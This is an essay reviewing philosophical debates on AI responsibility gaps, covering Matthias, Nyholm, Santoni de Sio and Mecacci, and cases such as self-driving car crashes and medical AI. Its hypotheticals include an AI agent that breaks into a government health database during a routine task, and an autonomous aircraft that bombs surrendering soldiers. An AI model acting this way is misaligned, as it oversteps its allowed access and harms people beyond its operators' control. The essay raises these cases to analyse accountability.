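# Responsibility gaps created by artificial intelligence: the work of 4TU.Ethics philosophers

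## Matthias's argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible

When a machine injures people or costs them money, they usually know who should answer for it, either the person using it or the company that made it. Artificial intelligence makes this harder, because a system that learns its behaviour from data may cause harm that its user did not order and its maker did not foresee. A *responsibility gap* arises when an AI system causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, although it seems that someone should be. Andreas Matthias, of the computing centre at the University of Kassel in Germany, introduced the term in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. Philosophers have since argued about whether such gaps exist and what could close them.

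Some of the best-known replies come from the Netherlands. The 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, or 4TU.Ethics, is a collaboration of the universities of Delft, Eindhoven, Twente and Wageningen. The 4TU.Federation, in *Marcel Verweij (WUR) new Scientific Director 4TU.Ethics* (2022), counted eighty active researchers in the centre's network. Sven Nyholm was at Eindhoven when he published *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), which starts from two crashes of automated cars in 2016 and answers writers after Matthias who also worried about responsibility gaps. It treats self-driving cars as partners in collaborations that humans supervise. Filippo Santoni de Sio was at Delft when he and Giulio Mecacci, of Radboud University, which is not part of 4TU, published *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That paper starts from Matthias's argument and divides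 the problem into four.

### Control and the operating manual

Matthias writes that calling a person responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that she is a fitting target for reactions such as resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. In either sense, she must have had control over her action and its consequences. For Matthias, this requires that she know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to decide freely among a suitable set of alternatives on the basis of those facts.

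With ordinary machines, the operating manual establishes who has control. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, and an operator who runs the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The manual can be implicit, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that burns normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode in normal use.

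Sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician or anyone else. Society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance.

Against this background, his argument has four premises:

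1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of *learning automata*, his term for machines that change their own rules of behaviour while in use, lack this knowledge and control for a growing class of the machines' actions.
3. Often no human being can make up for the loss by supervising the machine as it runs.
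4. Society will not give such machines up.

The first three premises imply that nobody is responsible for that class of actions, and the fourth implies that the class will keep growing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci restate this as a dilemma in which society can keep either machines that learn or human responsibility for what machines do. Matthias thinks society has in effect already chosen the machines.

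### From coder to creator

Matthias supports the second premise with a short history of programming, in which the programmer gives up a little more control at each step.

In conventional procedural programming, the programmer is a "coder". She writes every instruction, can inspect the machine's memory at any moment, and can explain to an observer how the program works. Any error is hers, and she can find and fix it. With the expert systems of early AI, she has slightly less control. She supplies facts and rules, and the system searches for conclusions in an order she may not know. But the rules remain readable, so she can still check and correct them.

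A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights rather than in readable rules. A training procedure gradually adjusts these weights until example inputs produce the desired outputs. The network's makers can feed it test patterns and watch the results, but they cannot look up the information it contains. Matthias thinks it is even more important that they cannot see what information is missing.

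In his account, reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, goes further because it removes the distinction between training and use. The system explores while it works, and what it has stored keeps changing, so even indirect testing never gives a complete picture. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, and the maker has to permit them if the system is to improve. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution varies and recombines candidate programs and keeps the most successful, which produces a program that no human wrote. Autonomous agents, such as space probes and web crawlers, also act out of their makers' sight, so a maker may hear of a fault only long after it happened.

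By the end of this progression, the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms". The control she has lost passes to the machine and, through it, to the users and situations it encounters, which nobody can list in advance.

### The stranded executive

Matthias's most developed example is an elevator. By 2004, some high-rise buildings had elevator systems that used neural networks and reinforcement learning to analyse traffic patterns and cut waiting and travel times. Suppose such a system leaves an important executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation to suit the building's traffic, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented what it did that day. A mathematician might be able to prove that the algorithm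 will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, but that proof would not rule out long waits before then.

Later in the paper Matthias explains why the manufacturer cannot simply switch the learning off. In a tower with ninety floors and sixteen elevators, a week-long conference on floor 34 changes the traffic. A good system will learn to leave idle elevators at that floor, and to stop doing so when the conference ends, but it can learn this only by trial and error. The executive's wait then results from the same process that makes the elevator useful, and the old rule that manufacturers are responsible for construction flaws does not obviously apply. Matthias does not discuss here the owner of the building, who chose to install the system.

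Matthias gives three more examples. The first is again a Mars vehicle, but this time its control program learns. It stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with estimates of how hard each crossing was, and drives into a hole because of what it has learned. In the second, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns to gallop around the apartment because galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. In the third, a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with the disease. Its designers had accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely.

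The cancer system fits the argument least well. Nothing in Matthias's description requires it to keep learning in the clinic, and its designers knew about the false alarms from the start. He excuses the elevator's manufacturer for a reason that has to do with learning, which is that it could not foresee the failure. But he excuses the cancer system's programmer because the limitations were clearly known beforehand and the programmer had done the best he could, which has nothing to do with learning.

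The cancer case does support the third premise. The system is meant for remote areas that have no experienced pathologist to check its diagnoses, and where there is one, the machine isn't needed. Matthias argues that people also cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, such as a radar-based flight control system, or one that handles too many variables too fast, such as a system controlling sixteen elevators or a nuclear power plant. In other cases, supervision is possible but too expensive.

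Matthias does not call for a ban on these machines, because simple, verifiable programs cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease automatically, and he believes that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. He ends by demanding that moral practice and legislation find a way to address the gap, though he does not propose one. Without one, he argues, society would unjustly blame people for what they could not sufficiently control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later classed his position as "fatalism", their word for treating the gap as new and intractable.

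### How well the premises hold

Matthias says in a footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the argument look stronger on the legal side than it is. Under strict liability, the law can make a company pay for damage without showing that the company was at fault, so a manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that it was unable to predict the damage. Matthias himself separates the two questions when he discusses the elevator, noting that even where the law finds nobody liable, one can still ask who is morally responsible. His argument could therefore establish only a gap in blame. Whether the victim gets compensation is a separate question, and his remarks on insurance suggest one way to provide it.

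In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning of their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It bears directly on how much a person has to foresee to be responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds that ignorance excuses officials only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake that she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Nyholm similarly argues that someone who uses equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable, can sensibly be held to account for the harm.

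By this standard the elevator's manufacturer is in a weak position. It knows that a system which learns by trial and error will sometimes serve somebody badly, since Matthias himself insists that such errors are unavoidable. A fixed rule that sent an elevator to any caller who had waited five minutes would have rescued the executive, and the engineers could have written it without understanding anything the network had learned. Matthias's partial reply is that statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run close to their best performance, is useless for settling responsibility because it does not guarantee against error. Yet people are routinely held responsible for risks they knowingly impose, even when they could not be certain what would happen in a particular case. All four of his examples involve familiar kinds of harm: a vehicle in a hole, a long wait, a wrong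 diagnosis, a collision. His argument is strongest for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, but he gives no clear example of one.

The fourth premise is also more convincing in some cases than in others. It is plausible for medical diagnosis in places without doctors, but much less so for a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop. A family could do without the dog, and its maker could sell it with a fixed gait.

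Matthias expected that useful machines would have to learn while they operate, but few AI systems today are learning automata in his strict sense. *SoftModel* (2026), which proposes a network that keeps growing in service, describes the usual practice, in which developers adjust a model's weights in training and then hold them constant. One reason, according to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), is that benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact version of a model, so a model that changed after release would lose them. Both papers offer ways to lift this restriction, so the practice may change.

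Learning during use makes Matthias's problem worse, but the problem also arises with models whose weights are fixed before use. A fixed model does give its maker an advantage that the elevator company lacked, since the system that the engineers tested is the system that runs. But it is still a neural network, so everything Matthias wrote about unreadable weights applies to it. An AI agent that carries out tasks for a user will also meet situations that no tester tried. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends Matthias's argument to such agents on the ground that their users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what they do. Complete control is too strict a requirement, since no driver has it over a car on ice, and Matthias requires only enough control. The developer of a fixed but opaque model can usually restrict or withdraw it, but she often cannot say which input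 will make it fail. Such a model therefore threatens the knowledge condition more than the control condition.

### Weapons, and many hands

Nobody was responsible when the technician lost the vehicle on Mars, and nobody minded. One may therefore ask why the harm a learning machine does should not count as an accident too. Matthias says little about this beyond pointing to the growing number of cases.

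In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent, because a system that learns and chooses for itself may make choices they did not intend. The commanding officer did not choose the target. The machine cannot be responsible either, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and people cannot punish something that cannot suffer. But Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, and that killing without meeting this condition treats the enemy like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible but think that a person of sufficiently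 high standing could accept responsibility in advance, like someone signing a blank cheque.

Responsibility gaps can also arise without learning machines. The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define it more strictly, as occurring when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any of its members responsible. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes this definition in its review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. Thompson gives oil spills and bank failures as examples of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps in blame well before learning machines did, and that AI creates new versions of the problem and makes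 it more opaque. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force.

Under the strict definition, a collective can still answer for the harm. Matthias's reasoning is loose on this point because he treats the manufacturer and the programmer as if they were the same person. The manufacturer of an elevator is a company. It decided how to test the system, what limits to build into it and what to tell the buyer, so it may be to blame even if no single programmer could have foreseen the executive's half hour on the 34th floor.

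## Nyholm's view of self-driving cars as partners in human–robot collaboration

Nyholm opens his paper, which appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2018, with two crashes from 2016 because the companies involved answered the question of responsibility differently. On 14 February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, and Google wrote in its accident report, "We clearly bear some responsibility." In May, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode collided with a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla expressed sympathy for his family but stated that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their technology.

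American courts have since had to answer this question too. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, keeps the car in its lane, adjusts its speed to the traffic and can brake in an emergency, but the driver has to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who survived with serious injuries. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, as reported in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s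 $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has asked the appeals court to set the verdict aside.

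The compensation does not by itself show that Tesla did anything blameworthy, because the case went to trial on strict liability. But Florida law allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In a brief supporting Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that the company met industry standards, worked to reduce the risks and was less at fault than McGee. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025 on facts that the foundation considers materially similar. Before the trial, however, Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life", as Fortune (2025) reported. The appeal may therefore settle whether the law treats Tesla as a wrongdoer in this case or only holds it liable for compensation.

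### From randomising devices to supervised cars

Nyholm thinks that many philosophers start discussions of responsibility with the mistaken assumption that automated cars and weapons act on their own. He quotes Mark Coeckelbergh, who wrote that when a person uses an automated car "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine", and he finds a similar assumption in Sparrow's argument about killer robots. This assumption makes it hard to find a human with enough control to be responsible.

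Unpredictability alone, however, excuses nobody, as Nyholm's example of the dangerous randomising device showed. From this he infers that a machine can threaten human responsibility only if its unpredictability comes from significant agency of its own. He therefore asks what kind of agency such machines have, and he looks for the answer in what they can do. He distinguishes four grades, each of which an agent may have only within a limited domain:

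- *Basic agency* is the pursuit of goals on the basis of representations of the world. Philip Pettit's example is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- *Principled agency* adds rules about how to pursue the goals. A footballer tries to score, but within the rules of the game.
- *Supervised agency* adds an authority, such as a referee, who watches and can stop the agent or take over.
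- *Responsible agency* requires the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct, and to defend or change that conduct in response.

A self-driving car has basic agency because it navigates to a destination using sensors and an internal model of its surroundings. It also has principled agency, because its makers programmed it to follow traffic rules. This agency is supervised, since the person in the car or the engineers who monitor and update it can always step in. But the car does not have responsible agency, because it cannot discuss the reasons for its actions. Nyholm compares it to a small child, though a child can do many more kinds of things.

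An agent under supervision may still be acting on its own. When a child plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her, Nyholm counts this as individual agency because playing was her idea. When a parent tells her to rake leaves and checks how she does it, they are doing the gardening together, even if she does most of the work. The difference is who set the goal. The passenger of a self-driving car, not the car, decides to go to the grocery store, while designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car has to drive. Nyholm concludes that the car's agency is *collaborative*, meaning that it acts together with people rather than on its own.

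Partners in a collaboration need not share responsibility equally. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The robbery was the adult's idea. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. The adult is responsible because he started and manages the robbery, and because he is the only fully responsible agent of the two.

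Nyholm then applies this to cars. In a case modelled on the Tesla crash, the responsible partner is the person in the car, who supervises the driving in autopilot mode and would take over if needed. In a case modelled on Google's car, responsibility falls mainly on the makers, who monitor the car's performance and update it until it drives as they think it should. Nyholm argues similarly about military robots. Commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it if it fails to achieve them, and engineers adjust it to the officers' wishes. A real gap might exist if a robot appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere and joined the fighting. Otherwise, Nyholm thinks the question is which human is most responsible, rather than whether anyone is.

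The driver in Key Largo fits the Tesla-type case only in part. McGee had the job of supervising the car, but at the decisive moment he was looking for his phone. Nyholm can still hold McGee responsible, because in Nyholm's view responsibility also depends on people's roles and on rights such as ownership. But then it matters whether people can fill the role. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm criticises, argued that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that nobody can fairly expect users to pay enough attention to prevent them. If they are right, a company that sells a car in need of constant supervision shares responsibility for the supervisor's lapses. The plaintiffs' lawyers in Miami made a related complaint, saying that the very name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead (Fortune, 2025).

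### When the five questions point to different people

Google's test car belonged to the company that ran it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer buys the car and the manufacturer keeps monitoring and updating it. The owner chooses the destination, the company determines how the car gets there, and the car collaborates with both. Nyholm proposes five questions for finding out who is most responsible, and says that people's rights and roles should also be considered. He does not try to settle how the owner and the company should divide the responsibility.

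Roos de Jong replies that the answers may point in different directions. Take a trip to the grocery store on which the car crashes halfway. The answers to the five questions might look like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Under whose supervision and control is the car driving? | The manufacturer, which monitors and updates it |
| Who can start the car, take over or stop it? | The owner, who is sitting in it |
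| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | A design team that has since moved on to other work |
| Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road? | A contractor that collects data from the cars |
| Who understands how it works, at least in outline? | An outside firm that wrote the software |

The owner wants groceries, the software firm wants to fulfil a contract, and they may never have heard of each other. Both collaborate with the car but not with each other, so nobody is in the position of the adult bank robber. De Jong relates this to the problem of many hands, and thinks responsibility is even harder to allocate when one machine takes part in several collaborations at once.

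De Jong also argues that identifying everyone involved would not close what John Danaher calls the *retribution gap*, in which people want someone punished but no one is a fitting target. People harmed by an agent's conduct tend to look for a culprit. Punishing a robot makes no sense, and a programmer who could not have foreseen the crash does not deserve punishment. Money does not close this gap. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would have all users of automated cars pay for accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, but Nyholm himself notes that many people would not find this enough. A rule could make the manufacturer's senior managers answer for every crash, but people may think it unfair to blame a manager fully for a death that the manager could hardly have anticipated. De Jong doubts that small shares of blame, spread over everyone in the table, would add up to an amount that fits the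 harm.

The grocery trip shows that it can be very hard to find out who is responsible for what, but not that nobody is responsible. If the software firm skipped a safety test, it is to blame for that whether or not it was on the same team as the owner. Blame also does not have to add up to a fixed total. When two drivers race each other and one of them kills a pedestrian, one driver's recklessness does not halve the other's guilt. The Miami jury divided fault between a driver and a company that had no common plan, at least for the purpose of damages. Its punitive award suggests that people can direct their wish to punish at a company when there is evidence of misconduct. The retribution gap remains only in cases where everyone took proper care. People may still want to punish someone in those cases, but they may be mistaken to want it.

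### Partners or instruments

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that cars have supervised agency and agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in each of his cases. But he denies that a car and its driver act together. Two people who go for a walk together differ from two who happen to walk side by side, and philosophers generally attribute the difference to the first pair's shared intention.

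They disagree about what a shared intention is. On Margaret Gilbert's account it involves obligations between the partners, and on John Searle's it is a basic biological phenomenon, so either account would exclude cars from the start. Köhler therefore uses Michael Bratman's theory, which gives Nyholm the best chance. According to Bratman, Anna and Ben intend to go for a walk together if and only if:

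1. Anna and Ben each intend that they go for the walk.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and through plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Suppose someone rides home in an automated car. The passenger intends to use the car to get home. The car, if it intends anything, intends to drive to a certain address. Neither has to intend that *they* drive home, and the car can do its job without such an intention. So the first condition fails, and the others fail with it. Köhler considers the reply that Nyholm means a group with a chain of command, where Bratman's picture of equal partners does not apply. Scott Shapiro has extended the theory to such groups by having the subordinate fit her plans to the authority's orders. But Shapiro's version still requires the members to have the shared intention, so the car fails this test as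 well.

Köhler thinks it is enough that people use the car as an instrument. They already use some agents that way, such as horses and police dogs. Whoever trains and sells an attack dog must prepare it properly for its job, make sure that the handler can control it, and warn the handler of the risks. The handler must keep it from harming bystanders. Whoever neglects these duties is responsible if the dog bites someone as a result. Köhler applies the same norms to the makers and users of AI, but more strictly, because they have more control over their systems than people have over dogs.

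Köhler also compares a dog with a machine that behaves randomly. If each has a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander, which one a person chooses seems to make no moral difference. This comparison undermines Nyholm's claim that unpredictability becomes a special problem when it comes from a machine's agency. Köhler suggests that even the bank robber is responsible, because the robber uses the child as an instrument.

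Nyholm could answer that he never meant anything as demanding as Bratman's conditions. He defines collaborative agency as doing things together with somebody else, and he identifies it by asking who set the goal and who supervises. But it is not clear what collaboration then adds. As Köhler points out, the five questions are the same ones we would ask after an accident with any instrument. Köhler's own account also handles the grocery trip better. The seller and the user of a dog have separate duties, and we can blame either without showing that they worked together.

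In the remaining cases, everyone met their duties and the risk was low, but somebody still got hurt. Köhler calls these accidents, not responsibility gaps. This is reasonable as long as people had good grounds to accept the risk, but it will not reassure someone who, like Matthias, expects machines to cause more and more harm of this kind.

### When humans lose control

Nyholm limits his view to machines that people can control, even if only indirectly, and that they can update or at least stop. He concedes that if people lost control of an advanced robot altogether, they could no longer count as its collaborators, and a genuine responsibility gap could appear. Such cases would need a different framework, which he does not provide. For cars and weapons, he thinks it is imperative to build only systems that people will be able to control.

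This limit is hard to apply to AI agents that act online. In a hypothetical case that is not Nyholm's, a company gives an agent a routine task, and the agent breaks into a government health database before anyone notices. The government finds out three months later. Nobody exercised control in time if control means being able to prevent an act as it happens, but the company had control if it means being able to shut the agent down or retrain it later.

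Nyholm's treatment of Google's car suggests that being able to correct a system later is enough for control, since engineers who update a car's software do not steer it through traffic. If so, the company is responsible for the break-in and there is no responsibility gap. This seems right, because a company that gives an agent access to outside systems has reason to expect that the agent may enter one it shouldn't. But an update cannot undo harm, so the ability to correct a system later is a weak basis for saying that someone controlled what it did. If the company knew of the break-in during those three months, it is also to blame for keeping quiet, whatever view one takes of machine agency.

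### Taking responsibility for opaque medical AI

Nyholm has since moved from Eindhoven to LMU Munich, and he focuses more on responsibility gaps in his later work. In a 2023 book chapter, he distinguishes gaps concerning past events from those concerning future duties, and "blame gaps" from "praise gaps", in which nobody deserves credit for a good outcome. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argued in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that some medical AI systems create such gaps.

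Their main example is a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his own classifies it as benign with high confidence. Nobody can see how the system reaches its conclusions. The radiologist has disagreed with it before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

Doctors normally have duties to anticipate errors, explain a diagnosis, answer for harm afterwards and prevent the same mistake from happening again. Lang and colleagues argue that an opaque system may make these duties impossible to fulfil, and that because people can only have duties they are able to fulfil, each of the four may leave a gap. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take responsibility for things they are not, strictly speaking, to blame for. Hospitals and their staff would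 take on explaining diagnoses and answering for past harm, and developers would take on anticipating and correcting errors. The radiologist would admit to the patient that his reliance on the system had caused grave harm, and apologise for failing in his responsibility as a doctor. The hospital might help cover the costs, and the developers would use the error to improve the system.

To explain why people should take responsibility even if they are not to blame, Lang and colleagues borrow Shlomo Cohen's idea of *forced supererogation*, in which someone must choose between going beyond the call of duty and doing something wrong but not blameworthy. They think refusing responsibility would be wrong because doctors and developers chose to use an opaque system when they knew, or had reason to know, that it would leave responsibility gaps.

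In principle, this is compatible with what Nyholm wrote in 2017, when he allowed for genuine responsibility gaps and warned against treating all cases alike. Lang and colleagues likewise leave open whether their proposal works outside medicine. They consider it less plausible for self-driving cars than for armies or police forces, which have clear organisational structures.

But the reasoning has changed. The radiologist could have overruled the system, and its makers can update it, so nobody has lost control in the sense of the 2017 paper. Lang and colleagues instead attribute the gaps to the system's opacity. They also find it strange to conclude that a human who collaborates with an AI should therefore bear all of the responsibility, since they see the collaboration as a reason not to give the human the full blame. In the bank robbery, the adult was also collaborating, but Nyholm held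 him alone responsible.

The earlier paper is more convincing on one point. Doctors and developers who knowingly choose a tool with unforeseeable errors resemble the user of the randomising device. They are responsible in the ordinary way for imposing that risk, whether or not they volunteer to take responsibility. If the system makes fewer mistakes than radiologists do, they may also have been right to impose it. In that case nobody deserves blame for the patient's death, and it is harder to see why it would be wrong to decline responsibility for it. The proposal is more persuasive as an account of what doctors owe a patient's family, which may include an explanation and an apology even when the doctors did nothing wrong.

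## Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four kinds of responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" has several meanings and that AI can undermine each kind in its own way. The radiologist's patient, for example, may have been owed an explanation even if nobody was to blame for the missed tumour. Learning is only one cause of responsibility gaps, so simpler systems can create them too. Other causes include opacity, commercial secrecy and the involvement of many organisations.

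Drawing on legal philosophy and the ethics of engineering, they distinguish four kinds of responsibility:

| Kind | Definition | What people lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | An incentive to take care, and a fitting target for victims' anger |
| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain their reasons and actions to others in some circumstances | Trust, and an understanding of one another's conduct |
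| Public accountability | The duty of public agents to explain and justify their conduct to a public forum | Democratic control and a check on abuses of power |
| Active responsibility | The forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals and values | Protection against harm that has not happened yet |

### How AI opens each gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the *culpability* gap with a road crash. One company builds the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third develops the machine learning, using data from other drivers. Public agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The crash was avoidable, but no individual could have predicted or prevented it, so everyone has a legitimate excuse. They warn that if such excuses become common, the people who design and run these systems will have less reason to be careful. Victims may find it harder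 to get compensation, and people with nobody to blame may feel helpless or look for a scapegoat.

Whether this is a real gap depends on what made the crash avoidable. Suppose the software company knew that its cameras worked poorly in low sun, and a mapping firm knew that a certain junction faced west. Together they could have prevented the crash. The manufacturer that hired both firms would then need a good explanation for why nobody had the job of putting the two facts together. A gap remains only if it was reasonable not to give anyone that job.

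*Moral accountability* is less threatening than blame. People constantly ask each other why they were late or why they turned down a job, often just to understand each other better. For example, a doctor who, like the radiologist, relies on an opaque diagnostic system cannot tell her patient how it reached its result. Even when designers understand a system, their company may hide its workings from users to protect itself against industrial espionage.

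The doctor can still explain why she used the system, how often it is wrong and what she would have concluded without it. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. But she cannot give the reason for this diagnosis, and the patient may need it to decide whether to seek a second opinion.

Gaps in *public accountability* often have more to do with who runs a system than with the algorithm. In a traditional welfare office, caseworkers met claimants and had considerable discretion. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who manage the data. The public rarely sees their work, and many of them work for private companies that do not answer to voters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors that could not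 or would not explain failures in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Agencies also exchange data, so a citizen may struggle to find out who can correct an error in her file. These problems can arise without machine learning, so they are the best support for the claim that simpler systems can also create responsibility gaps.

As with the grocery trip, someone may still be responsible even when we don't know who. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. It was very hard to say how much responsibility each crew member and designer bore, but several of them bore some. Similarly, a welfare agency whose contractor refuses to explain an error still owes the claimant an answer, and it may be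 to blame for signing a contract that lets the contractor stay silent.

The example of a gap in *active responsibility* is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that their effects on privacy, well-being or political freedom are not her concern. Other people know their duty but cannot fulfil it. Soldiers who know the laws of war may still use an AI weapon illegally because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from their superiors.

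The manager's case looks like plain neglect of duty. Nothing about AI prevents her from considering the harm her products might do, and if she should have considered it, people can fairly blame her when it happens. The handbook chapter takes a similar view of developers in general. Because they often cannot predict what their systems will decide, they have to think harder than other designers about what could go wrong.

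The word "gap" fits better when nobody has the duty. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic system that becomes less accurate as the hospital's patients change, when neither the hospital nor the developer has assigned anyone to check it. Even then, the hospital is excused only if it had no reason to know that someone should check. Active responsibility therefore seems to be mainly a way to prevent the other gaps. A manager who thinks about harm in advance can make sure that doctors understand a system's limits and that somebody monitors it.

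### Fatalism and the tolerance level

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci then criticise replies that address only part of the problem. They count both Matthias and Sparrow as fatalists, who consider the gap intractable. The label fits Matthias's dilemma, but he ends by demanding a remedy. Sparrow proposes a remedy, which is not to use the weapons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that Matthias and Sparrow consider only culpability. This is largely true, although Matthias mentions the ability to explain one's intentions and beliefs as one meaning of responsibility.

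"Deflationism" is the view that the gap is neither new nor a problem. In its simplest form, it holds that if AI reduces deaths, it doesn't matter much whether anyone is to blame for those that remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this ignores people's rights and who bears the risk.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend a more careful version. They start from how people assign responsibility when a bridge collapses. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability it has to meet. It might have to last a hundred years and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if it gives way in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because a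 stronger bridge would have used resources that people needed elsewhere.

For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is reliable enough. Suppose a malaria drug is reliable enough if at most one in a thousand people who take it suffer hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug falls short of this standard. Simpson and Müller think the company may owe the patient compensation but can still be justified in selling the drug if its benefits outweigh the risk.

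Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to killer robots. In their view, a commander who sends out robots that are not competent to fight is responsible for what the robots do, just as a commander who arms children is responsible for what the children do. But even good robots will sometimes kill civilians, and some of these deaths will leave a "blameworthiness gap". Simpson and Müller accept this gap provided that the robots put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and the risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

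They do not simply count lives. To show why, they use an example that they partly take from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose between several policies:

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
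| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than halving it, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of the others. Reducing the risk unequally makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think killer robots could reduce risk in this way. The soldiers they replace would face no risk, and enemy civilians would face less than from a human army.

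Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable. But they think Simpson and Müller come close to begging the question by assuming that society can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as it does for bridges, which lawyers now dispute. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has pointed out that the usual assumptions about what a defendant could foresee may not hold for AI. Developers may not even be able to know that their system discriminates. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that "as low as technologically feasible" sounds like a matter for engineers to settle. They compare this with medical negligence, where courts have become less willing to let the profession's own opinion decide what counts as proper care.

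The worry about engineers is only partly fair, because Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level a "normative concept" and give public authorities the duty to regulate, test and license. They think the public may be responsible if the rules are too lax and engineers follow them in good faith. But engineers would still have a great deal of influence over what counts as feasible.

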